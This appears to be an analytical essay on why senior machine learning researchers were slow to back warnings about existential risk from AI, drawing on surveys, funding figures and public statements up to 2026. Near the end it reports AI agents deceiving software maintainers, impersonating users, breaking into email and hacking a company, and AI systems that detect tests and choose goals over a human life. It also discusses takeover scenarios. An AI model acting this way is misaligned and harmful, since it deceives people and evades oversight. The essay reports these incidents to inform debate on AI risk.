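Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents still did not generally rate this work above other AI research. However, the share who called the problem very important, or among the most important in the field, rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022 and was 54% in 2023. The 2023 respondents also thought the problem harder than the 2016 respondents had. In both 2022 and 2023, 57% called it harder or much harder than other AI problems.

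Hamming's rule predicts this pattern, because somebody who thinks a problem is important and hard but sees no good way to attack it will say that working on it now is less valuable. But somebody who thinks the problem is important and a century away will give the same answer, and the survey had no question about reasons.

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who thought the work less valuable than other AI research fell from 63% to 40%, and the share who thought it more valuable rose from about 8% to 27%. The median answer moved from "less valuable" to "as valuable". The 2022 survey closed in August, before ChatGPT came out, and the date by which respondents expected machines to do every task was only a year earlier than in the 2016 survey, so shorter timelines can't explain much of the change.

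New research problems might explain the change in respondents' views. By 2022, many respondents would have seen safety papers at the conferences they attended, and some would have reviewed them. It makes sense that they also rated the problem as harder. Someone who has never tried to specify an objective may assume, as Bengio once did, that engineers will just build machines that do what we want. Reading about a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a heavy box makes this assumption less plausible, and also shows where research might begin.

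I would not put too much weight on this. Different people answered in each year, and the subject had become more respectable in the meantime, which could have raised the ratings even if nobody had found a new problem to work on. Most respondents were also fairly junior, though this seems to have mattered little on a related question. In 2023, 56% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents.

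### Seven years between the problems and the endorsements

If senior academics had kept quiet mainly because there were no problems to work on, more of them should have spoken up once there were. The supply of problems grew quickly in 2016. In June 2017, Wängberg and colleagues listed proposed ways to make an agent accept shutdown, citing one paper from 2010, one from 2015 and six from 2016. That is a tiny sample, and a list made in 2017 will favor recent work. But the Berkeley group's paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them, also appeared in 2016, at NeurIPS, one of the two leading machine learning conferences.

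Hardly any senior machine learning academics began to back concerns about existential risk in the three years after 2016. Most senior endorsements came in 2023.

Some of the problems were also much older than 2016. Amodei and colleagues report considerable earlier research on safe exploration and distributional shift. The Berkeley work builds on Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inferring people's objectives, which Ng and Abbeel followed up in 2004. When Ng said in 2015 that he did not know how to work productively on AI turning evil, he had already helped to invent one of the main tools that Russell's group would use on that problem. But he had developed it for other purposes, and nobody had yet shown how to apply it to the problem of an off switch.

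The best defence of this explanation is that fields grow slowly. A student who started a doctorate in 2016 after reading "Concrete Problems" would have finished around 2021, and would not have been a full professor by 2023. Established professors rarely abandon a successful research programme for a new one. But professors can notice a new field without joining it, so this delay affects who does the research much more than who can comment on it.

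Bengio's account of 2023 is harder to reconcile with this explanation. After ChatGPT he began to read more about AI safety and reached what he calls a "critically important conclusion", that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. He spoke up even though no one had shown him a workable approach to the problem. Years earlier, when the danger seemed far away, the lack of one had been a reason to leave the subject to others, but it became a reason for alarm once he expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years.

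### Speaking without a research programme

Hamming's rule is about what scientists should work on, not what they should say in public. If physicists had believed that antigravity was likely to be invented within a few decades and might kill everyone, they would have had good reason to say so, and the lack of a reasonable attack on the problem would have made the warning more urgent.

A warning also takes much less time than a research programme. Many of the senior researchers who called for a ban on autonomous weapons in July 2015 did no research on arms control. They could similarly have said that existential risk was serious, that they did not know how to reduce it, and that somebody should fund research to find out.

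A shortage of problems could still have kept professors quiet indirectly, because the subject rarely came up in their work. Professors learn about a topic from the papers they review, the talks they attend and the students who want to write a thesis on it. There was little to publish on existential risk, so there were few such papers, talks and students, and many professors may never have had occasion to form an opinion. Hamming set aside Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, to think about the larger questions in his field, and he presented this as unusual. The unworried strangers Krueger met at conferences fit this account well.

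Having no research programme on existential risk did not stop the field's best-known sceptics, Ng, LeCun and Etzioni, from discussing it with journalists for years.

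## Funders, employers and researchers' own stake in their work

People who worry about existential risk often suspect that AI researchers kept quiet because of money, their employers and pride. These are less respectable reasons to leave a subject alone than a shortage of research problems.

The suspicion that researchers' own interests kept them from backing these concerns combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that nobody would fund work on existential risk. The second is that companies, which hired many leading academics after 2012, discouraged them from voicing concern. The third is that people resist the thought that their life's work might do great harm.

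### Money for safety research

Before 2015 there was very little money for work on existential risk from AI. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organizations explicitly trying to reduce this risk spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), neither of which was a machine learning department. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016.

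These figures are rough because they leave out mainstream research on topics such as software verification, and the estimates for companies rest on guesses about staff time and pay. But the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Even if safety spending that year was ten times the estimate, the government's spending on AI in general was still over 30 times as large.

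The first sizeable sum for academics to work on AI safety came from Elon Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. He said he was responding to the institute's open letter, in which "all these leading AI researchers" had called safety important. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that nearly 300 teams applied for grants and 37 received a total of about $7 million over up to three years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, contributed $1,186,000 of this because there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover.

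Several grant winners were senior. Tom Dietterich was president of AAAI, Manuela Veloso was a past president, and Francesca Rossi was president of the field's main international conference organization. Dietterich's project was about how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not anticipated, and Veloso's was about getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Only some of the projects, such as MIRI's, were about superintelligence, and others covered the economy or autonomous weapons, so a professor could accept a grant without saying anything about extinction.

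The grants were also small. They averaged about $189,000, or $63,000 a year over three years, which might pay for one doctoral student. The largest was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), and the others averaged about $153,000. One of the smaller grants was $49,310, enough to employ a part-time researcher for a year, according to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015).

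The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that low budgets and long application forms had put off some strong applicants from leading institutions, and that this might partly explain why few winning projects involved deep learning. Ambitious deep learning professors had better ways to raise money. Two years earlier, Google had paid $44 million for Hinton's three-person company.

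Larger grants followed, including two from Open Philanthropy. One paid for most of the launch of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The other went to Bengio's institute, and Open Philanthropy divided it between two universities (Open Philanthropy, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017).

| Year | Recipients | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 37 projects chosen by the Future of Life Institute | About $7 million over up to three years | About $2.3 million |
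| 2016 | Russell and colleagues, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.1 million |
| 2017 | Bengio and colleagues, University of Montreal | $1.6 million over four years | $400,000 |
| 2017 | Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, McGill University | $800,000 over four years | $200,000 |

Together these grants came to about $4 million a year, or a third of 1% of what the US government expected to spend on AI research in 2016.

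Money limited what Russell could do. He thought his centre could eventually spend about $7 million a year, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who might provide a substantial sum soon. It also knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on reducing these risks. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy asked Bengio how much he could use productively for safety research, he said $400,000 a year and got all of it.

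Bengio's institute was already fairly well funded. In 2016 Google gave $3.37 million to him and seven colleagues, which he told VentureBeat was more than any other company had given them. A lack of money helps explain why so few academics worked on existential risk before 2015. But Bengio had been receiving money for safety research since 2017, so it does not explain why he waited until 2023 to warn the public.

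### What the US government would pay for

In 2016 the White House asked researchers and the public what the government should do about AI. The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It advised the government to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to invest in research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed".

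The council was therefore not refusing to fund research on long-term risks, but its reasoning depends on the assumption that methods for making today's systems safe will also work on much more capable ones. Russell's argument is a reason to doubt that they will, because a faulty objective can look harmless in a weak system.

AAAI's submission to the White House asked for safety funding without backing the concern about existential risk. In the extracts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, calls for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and funding to support it. He also says that most AI researchers are sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom describes it, and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail AI research.

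A professional society that wanted more grants and fewer restrictions might have written this submission, but so could an honest sceptic who worried about unreliable software. Smith even suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, which would have restricted some of the society's own members.

Ian Goodfellow, a prominent deep learning researcher then at OpenAI, came closer to Russell's request when he wrote that building systems aligned with their users' values would be important over the very long term, and that public funding could help researchers work on this early. The government's research plan included safety and security among its seven strategies, according to FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI*, so researchers who wanted public money for safety had no obvious reason to think the subject was forbidden.

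The National Science Foundation did not invite proposals for a dedicated programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, until February 2023. It planned to spend $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The first $10.9 million went to 11 projects, according to the University of Pennsylvania's ASSET Center. That is about 1.4% of the more than $800 million that GovCIO reports the foundation spent on AI in fiscal 2023.

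The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* describes 11 projects, most of which have little to do with human extinction. The descriptions mention self-driving cars, home robots and power grids, though one project, at Harvard, covers the safety of generative AI in the "near and long term". The programme's first proposals were not due until 26 May 2023, so it could not have supported anyone before 2020 or paid for the warnings that Hinton and Bengio gave that spring.

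### Working for Google and Facebook

Hinton, LeCun and Ng, who joined Google, Facebook and Baidu in 2013 and 2014, were part of a wider move into industry. A study summarized by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago linked 42,000 AI researchers to US census records and found that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. The pay threshold for the top 1% of earners, or a figure close to it, rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia.

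Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, call the departure of AI professors from universities between 2004 and 2018 unprecedented. Most of those who left were not senior, however. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to go. The extent of the damage to universities is also in some doubt. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, denies in a report described by Inside Higher Ed that a distorted job market caused the shortage of AI professors.

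The departure of academics from universities may have had less effect on who spoke up than the company ties of many who stayed. After 2017, a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs. A professor who consulted for Google two days a month might hesitate to tell a newspaper that Google's main research programme could kill everyone.

Bengio's case suggests that employers were not the main reason for academics' silence. If they had been, he should have been more outspoken than Hinton and LeCun, because he turned down a formal position at Google, telling VentureBeat that he wanted to stay independent and did not need "the millions". But in 2016 he was still playing down the danger, while Hinton, who was on Google's payroll, had already told a reporter that he doubted people could control machines more intelligent than themselves.

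The comparison is imperfect because it involves only three people, and Bengio's group also took money from Google, IBM, Samsung and Intel. Still, hundreds of professors had weaker ties to industry than Hinton, and nearly all of them said less than he did about existential risk.

Companies were willing to discuss AI safety. Google employees helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper about the cleaning robot, and Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, recommended its list of problems to the White House. He wrote that solving them would help innovators build "better and safer real-world products". Companies have a commercial reason to fix a robot that knocks over vases, but human extinction is harder to bring up when planning a product. They may therefore have made it comfortable to discuss safety as a matter of product quality and awkward to discuss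 it as a matter of human survival, without telling anyone what to say.

### Hinton's departure and LeCun's

Hinton left Google in May 2023. After the *New York Times* implied he had left to criticize the company, he corrected it on Twitter. He wrote that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly" (Shawn Knight, *Artificial intelligence pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google over risks of emerging tech*).

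Hinton's account is the best evidence that employment affected what a senior researcher said. He describes a consideration he would have had to keep in mind, rather than a ban or a threat. Someone who feels loyal to an employer may leave things unsaid for years without being asked to.

But Hinton was explaining his resignation in 2023, when his opinion had only recently changed. He had worked for Google for ten years, and for most of that time he thought human-level AI was a long way off. He resigned soon after he became alarmed, so working there can have delayed his public warning by months at most, unless he was more worried in the 2010s than he now remembers. He could also afford to resign, which might have been much harder for a 35-year-old researcher with a mortgage.

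LeCun's departure from Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 is a weak test of the claim about employers, because he left to start his own AI company. A founder has at least as much to lose from public alarm as an employee does. If Meta had been holding him back, he should have become more willing to talk about existential risk after leaving. But if he went on dismissing the danger, he might be protecting his new company or saying what he had always thought, so we would learn much only if he changed his mind.

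His behaviour while he was still at Meta is better evidence. In his last years there, he said repeatedly that large language models would not lead to human-level AI, while Meta was spending billions of dollars on them. People who are afraid of their employer don't usually say such things about its largest investments. He and the company did not disagree about existential risk, so he had no dissent to hide. *Timeline of AI safety* records that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was also publicly dismissive of AI safety in 2017.

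Employers can affect public debate without changing anyone's mind. A company is unlikely to hire someone to run its AI laboratory who thinks the laboratory might end the world. The person it does hire gets a large budget and regular calls from journalists. LeCun's opinions could be sincere, and the public would still hear more of them because Facebook had hired him.

### Bengio on looking the other way

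Bengio's August 2023 essay is unusually good evidence for the psychological claim. He says that after reading Russell's book he still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe. He had not taken in what the argument meant for him and his career.

According to Yoshua Bengio, most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and this belief gives them the energy to continue. The thought that they may have contributed to something very destructive is painful, he says, so they brush it aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Bengio had worked on neural networks since 1986. For most of that time he thought of his research as a pure search for knowledge, and it never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous.

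Bengio described the emotional difficulty of changing one's mind after building a career and an identity around doing something useful. The BBC reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told them that.

Yoshua Bengio helped create the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and supported regulation against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He could campaign for all of these without changing his research. But if he had accepted that human-level AI might escape human control, he would have had to question his main project, the work on deliberate reasoning. People protecting their self-image would probably accept concerns that leave their work alone more readily than concerns that call it into question.

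However, an honest researcher who thought human-level AI was far off would have behaved the same way. Bengio did think so, and discrimination was already happening. His essay gives both explanations, and he may not know how much each contributed, since few people can tell in retrospect whether they believed an argument because it was good or convenient.

Hinton's case fits the claim less well, because he could keep working on AI without believing it was safe, as long as he thought that stopping would make no difference. He was already pessimistic in 2015 but continued his research. By 2023 part of him regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it otherwise.

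### The charge against the people who warned

The people who warned of existential risk had interests too. In 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $1.75 million, which depended on donors who thought superintelligence was dangerous. Its staff would have needed other work if they had concluded that there was no danger. Open Philanthropy also began to give much larger sums. *Timeline of AI safety* lists grants of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019.

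In 2023 Andrew Ng accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect them from smaller rivals. Saying that a product might overpower humanity also makes it sound impressive to investors.

These suspicions are reasonable, and the first applies with some force to organizations that exist only to reduce the risk, but much less to the senior academics. Russell began warning people in 2013, three years before his centre received its money. Musk gave his $10 million after researchers had signed the open letter, so the signatories could not have been counting on it. Bengio accepted $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy for his group in 2017 and did not begin to warn the public until six years later.

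The grants gave funders influence over research. Open Philanthropy let Bengio choose his projects, but it planned to decide in 2020 whether to renew the grant, and said it probably would not if he spent half or more of the money on work it found unpromising. It also hoped that he would encourage his students to join the safety research community. Without changing anyone's opinion, such grants can increase the number of worried researchers in the field over ten years by giving jobs to people who are already worried.

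Companies had the same effect on a far larger scale, by hiring people who wanted to make AI more capable. A machine learning professor in 2016 who cared only about money would have joined Google and said nothing about human extinction. By 2023, some leading AI companies were warning about extinction themselves, so it was less clear which opinion would earn a researcher more.

### Telling a motive from a disagreement

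A researcher's stated view does not show the motive behind it. LeCun's salary gave him a reason to call AI safe, but he may also have believed it was safe, and may have taken the job partly for that reason. Anyone who infers dishonesty from his salary assumes that the argument for danger is so strong that no honest expert could reject it.

A financial or emotional stake should still affect how much weight we give to someone's testimony. Suppose we start with even odds that the risk is serious, and that an expert with no stake would call AI safe 95% of the time if the risk were not serious and 30% of the time if it were. If this expert calls AI safe, the chance that the risk is not serious rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. If an expert with a large stake would call AI safe 95% of the time when the risk was not serious and 80% of the time when it was, the same testimony would raise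 the chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%.

With these invented figures, we learn very little from the second expert's reassurance, but it is not evidence of danger. The same calculation applies to a campaigner who would probably raise the alarm either way. To learn more, we would have to look at their arguments.

Better evidence about motives would come from people whose stake changed while the technical evidence stayed the same. If many researchers became more worried within a few months of leaving a company, while similar colleagues who stayed did not, their jobs had probably affected what they said. Some would have left because they were already worried, so their earlier private writing would help, and people who retired or whose employer closed their laboratory would be more informative than people who resigned over safety.

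An anonymous survey could also compare university and company researchers of the same age and specialty. Anonymity would remove most of the pressure from employers, but researchers would still want to think well of themselves. If company researchers answered differently in the survey than they do in public, that would therefore point to pressure from employers. A difference between the two groups' survey answers could come from self-image, selection into company jobs, or a difference in what the groups know.

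Bengio asks people on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. This is good advice, but nobody else can check the result. Researchers could state in advance what an AI system would have to do to change their minds, and colleagues could then check whether they kept their word when a system did it.

### Who should speak first

If a lack of money kept academics quiet, the professors who received grants between 2015 and 2017 should have begun to warn people within a year or two. The largest increase in academics' public support for these concerns should also have come after a large increase in funding.

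If employers were the reason few researchers voiced concern about existential risk, professors with no company ties should have spoken first, followed by people who had just left a company, while current employees should have said little. Warnings of extinction from senior employees would count against this explanation, unless their company had come to see some advantage in the warnings.

We would expect self-image to have held back the people with the most to regret. Students and newcomers would find the danger easier to accept than the founders of deep learning would, and founders who did accept it would describe the experience as painful. Accepting it would also be easier for founders who could turn to other work they were proud of, so we would expect many of them to take up safety research rather than retire.

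## Who changed position after 2022 and who did not

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By the end of May 2023, Hinton and Bengio had both signed a public warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and had seen the same systems, did not sign and still dismisses the danger. The wider field's estimates of the risk did not rise between anonymous surveys taken before and after ChatGPT's release.

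### Five public texts

The table lists five widely reported texts that senior machine learning academics signed or helped write, because signatures are easier to date than opinions. The last is *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026, which concerns the AI company Anthropic.

| Text | What signers endorsed | Senior machine learning academics |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Bengio and Russell, among others |
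| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Hinton, Bengio and Russell, among others |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Governments and companies should prepare for extreme risks, including loss of control | At least 8 of the 25 authors |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio and Russell, among others |
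| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Anthropic is not a safe AI company | Judea Pearl, Thomas Dietterich and perhaps a few more |

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2015 open letter, published the pause letter eight days after GPT-4 came out. The letter raised the risk of losing control of civilization, but also concerns about machines spreading propaganda and taking over fulfilling jobs. Signing it, like signing the 2015 letter, therefore did not show which risk a person feared. But the 2015 letter only recommended more research, while the pause letter called for some work to stop.

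Signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 showed backing much more clearly than signing the Asilomar principles. Principle 21 at Asilomar let signatories scale their efforts to whatever they thought the risk was. The 2023 statement ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war, so somebody who put the risk at one in a million could hardly sign it in good faith. It left open when the danger might arrive, what might cause it and what governments should do. Academics could also sign it without opposing the AI companies. Lovely notes that Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by the heads of the top AI laboratories.

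Hinton and Bengio were then listed first on a position paper that appeared in October 2023 and, after revision, in *Science* the following May. They went well beyond the one-sentence statement, warning of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and saying that nobody knew how to align AI behavior reliably with complex values. Their co-authors included Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell of Berkeley, Frank Hutter of Freiburg, Shai Shalev-Shwartz of the Hebrew University and Philip Torr of Oxford. In 2015, Alexander had found only three senior people in machine learning who clearly said that the danger required work in advance. These eight are not a representative sample of the field, however, because people join a paper they already agree with.

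The superintelligence statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition. Its preamble lists extinction among its concerns, along with economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Ten years earlier, many researchers had avoided the subject partly because of its association with Kurzweil and Musk.

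The Center for AI Safety led the last of the five texts and released it the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that over 1,000 people signed within a week. Of the roughly 90 names on the website at publication, two clearly belong to senior machine learning academics: Dietterich, and Judea Pearl, who won a Turing Award for his work on probability and causal reasoning. A more generous count would add people such as David Haussler, who worked on machine learning theory before turning to genomics. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not among those names.

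This statement is poor evidence of who backs concerns about existential risk. It mentions AI escaping human control only as something Anthropic warns about. Signers had to agree that Anthropic was reckless to race ahead, but not that the warning was correct. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed it two months after complaining about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). So did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Dietterich could also sign without withdrawing his objections to the AI Impacts questions about extinction.

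Pearl was among the few who already backed the concern before 2020. In a 2019 endorsement of *Human Compatible*, he wrote that the book had converted him to Russell's worries about controlling superintelligent machines.

### Hinton and Bengio since 2023

Bengio has added to his reasons for concern. He told Lovely that he first worried because nobody knew how to make a superhuman AI safe, and then realized that even a reliable method would not be enough, because somebody could use the same knowledge to build an unsafe system. A small minority of people want machines that are smarter than humans and have interests of their own, and he would make it a crime to work towards such machines, like cloning humans. He also came to prefer the term "loss of control" to "existential risk", since people could lose control of an AI that did not destroy them.

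By October 2025 Yoshua Bengio expected major risks within five to ten years, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. He was now citing experiments as well as arguments. In some of these experiments, an AI system had to choose between its assigned goals and a person's life, and it chose the goals.

Bengio had also changed what he worked on. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory that aims to build AI systems that make predictions about the world but take no actions of their own. It began with $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio expected this to fund about 18 months of research, or about $20 million a year. That is about 50 times the amount he told Open Philanthropy he could use productively in 2017.

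Hinton has mostly campaigned. In November 2026 he hosted the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Shivaune Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

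Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In his definition of a takeover, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, AI systems that pursue goals "call the shots", and someone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

Christiano is not a professor, so his warning is little evidence of what academics thought. But he could describe events that Russell and LeCun could only imagine when they argued in 2019. Earlier in 2026, in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers blocked it, the agent lied to them, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched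 for the request, and broke into a maintainer's email account. Christiano also warned that AI systems can recognize tests and adjust their behavior to suit the evaluator, so good behavior in a test is less reassuring than it looks.

### The researchers who were not persuaded

LeCun blames the engineers for such incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a later interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called the recent incidents "totally preventable". He said the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, were leaky and "horribly designed", and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

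Russell could cite that last remark to support his argument, because his coffee robot also does exactly what its objective rewards. As in the 2019 Facebook debate, the disagreement is still about whether engineers will find and correct such faults before one of them does irreversible harm.

LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current systems were not smart enough to control humanity. He expected AI to improve gradually in many areas, so that no superhuman system could suddenly appear. He also said that developing AI would be safer than building jets if proper safety standards were in place.

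These reasons differ from his main argument in 2019, which did not depend on how capable AI was. The claim that today's systems are not smart enough could stop being true, so more capable systems might change his mind, at least on this point. He has not changed his mind since leaving Meta for his own company.

Ng briefly seemed open to persuasion. A week after the extinction statement, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and planned to talk to people who might explain the danger to him. Later that year he told a US Senate forum that the extinction warnings were science fiction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng said so again in September 2026 and called the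 warnings a public relations effort to influence regulation.

His reasons have changed more than his conclusion. In 2015 his main objection was that the danger was too distant to work on usefully. In his 2023 letter he wrote that he did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction at all, and he did not mention dates. An earlier expected date for advanced AI would have resolved his 2015 objection but not the one in the letter.

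Other senior researchers talk about different problems. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford created ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest that Hinton's group won in 2012. In August 2026 she said that Silicon Valley should examine its own part in the public's growing fear of AI (小小, 2026, *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*). In an interview that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published as *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), she asked people to stop saying that AI will "replace" humans and to think of it as augmenting them. Neither remark is about extinction. The chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy her company for $8.2 billion and make her its chief scientist, so, like LeCun, she has a commercial interest in how people feel about AI.

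Michael Jordan, the Berkeley professor who had called talk of the singularity more philosophical than scientific, argued in "A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI" (2025) that researchers who model AI on individual human intelligence overlook how much of that intelligence is social. He proposed that they instead design whole systems with economics and social welfare in mind. Etzioni turned to a more immediate harm, launching TrueMedia in 2024, a nonprofit that built tools for detecting political deepfakes. This fits his view in 2016 that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about but not urgent.

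In 2015, Richard Sutton already expected advanced AI to arrive soon. He disagrees about values, specifically whether humans ought to remain in charge. Evidence about when advanced AI will arrive or how AI systems behave in tests would not settle that dispute. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called it speciesist to oppose building superintelligent AI. Sutton has made the same arguments, according to Bengio, who told Lovely that they gave him "the creeps".

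### Anonymous opinion before and after ChatGPT

In his 2023 letter, Ng also cited Chris Manning, a leading language researcher at Stanford. Manning believed that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community thought the risks could be mitigated and did not share the views of people who talked about existential risk. A week earlier, Hendrycks had told *The New York Times* almost the opposite, that many people in the field were privately worried.

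The AI Impacts survey helps check both claims because its organizers asked nearly the same questions in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in October 2023. The table shows the results Grace and colleagues report, including the 2016 figures where they give them.

| Survey answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
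| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who put that chance at 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Respondents who wanted safety research to have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Manning and Hendrycks were both partly right. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, including 48% of those who thought good outcomes were more likely. A researcher could therefore belong to Manning's quiet majority and still see a chance of catastrophe that most people would find alarming.

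The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell by ten percentage points in the year when Hinton and Bengio spoke up. There were 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

The fall is more than four times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A change in who answered could explain it, because the organizers invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two. However, Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions, and that seniority had little effect on the answers. Respondents in 2023 also gave slightly lower chances to extreme outcomes of both kinds, perhaps because many had become less inclined to expect anything extreme.

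The organizers also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023, 47% of the people who received one version of the question put the chance that AI would cause this at 10% or more. Another version asked only about cases in which people could not control advanced AI, and 51% gave at least 10%. The second figure should be lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions and the gap is small enough to be chance, but the answers do not look carefully calculated.

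Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, reports a check on whether worried people had been more willing to take part. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Activists therefore probably did not inflate the result. But the result is also weaker evidence that respondents had been hiding their convictions, because people who have hardly considered a question are not suppressing an opinion about it.

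Researchers were much less enthusiastic about slowing down than about safety research. In 2023 the survey organizers asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 39% wanted faster progress. These answers suggest that most researchers did not want what the signatories of the pause letter were asking for, although the letter proposed a six-month pause in training the largest systems, not five years of slower progress.

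A survey of professors alone gives a similar impression. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll by the Generation Lab, a polling firm, that asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic. But many computer science professors do not work on machine learning, and a person can be optimistic while putting the chance of extinction at 5%.

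There is little anonymous survey evidence from after 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when it posted Grace's FAQ on 31 October 2025. Grace also mentions a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues with over 4,000 respondents, but only 4% of invitees replied, compared with 15% in her own 2023 round. Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, published in February 2025, had no earlier round for comparison. It is therefore unknown whether the agent incidents of 2026 have changed private opinion.

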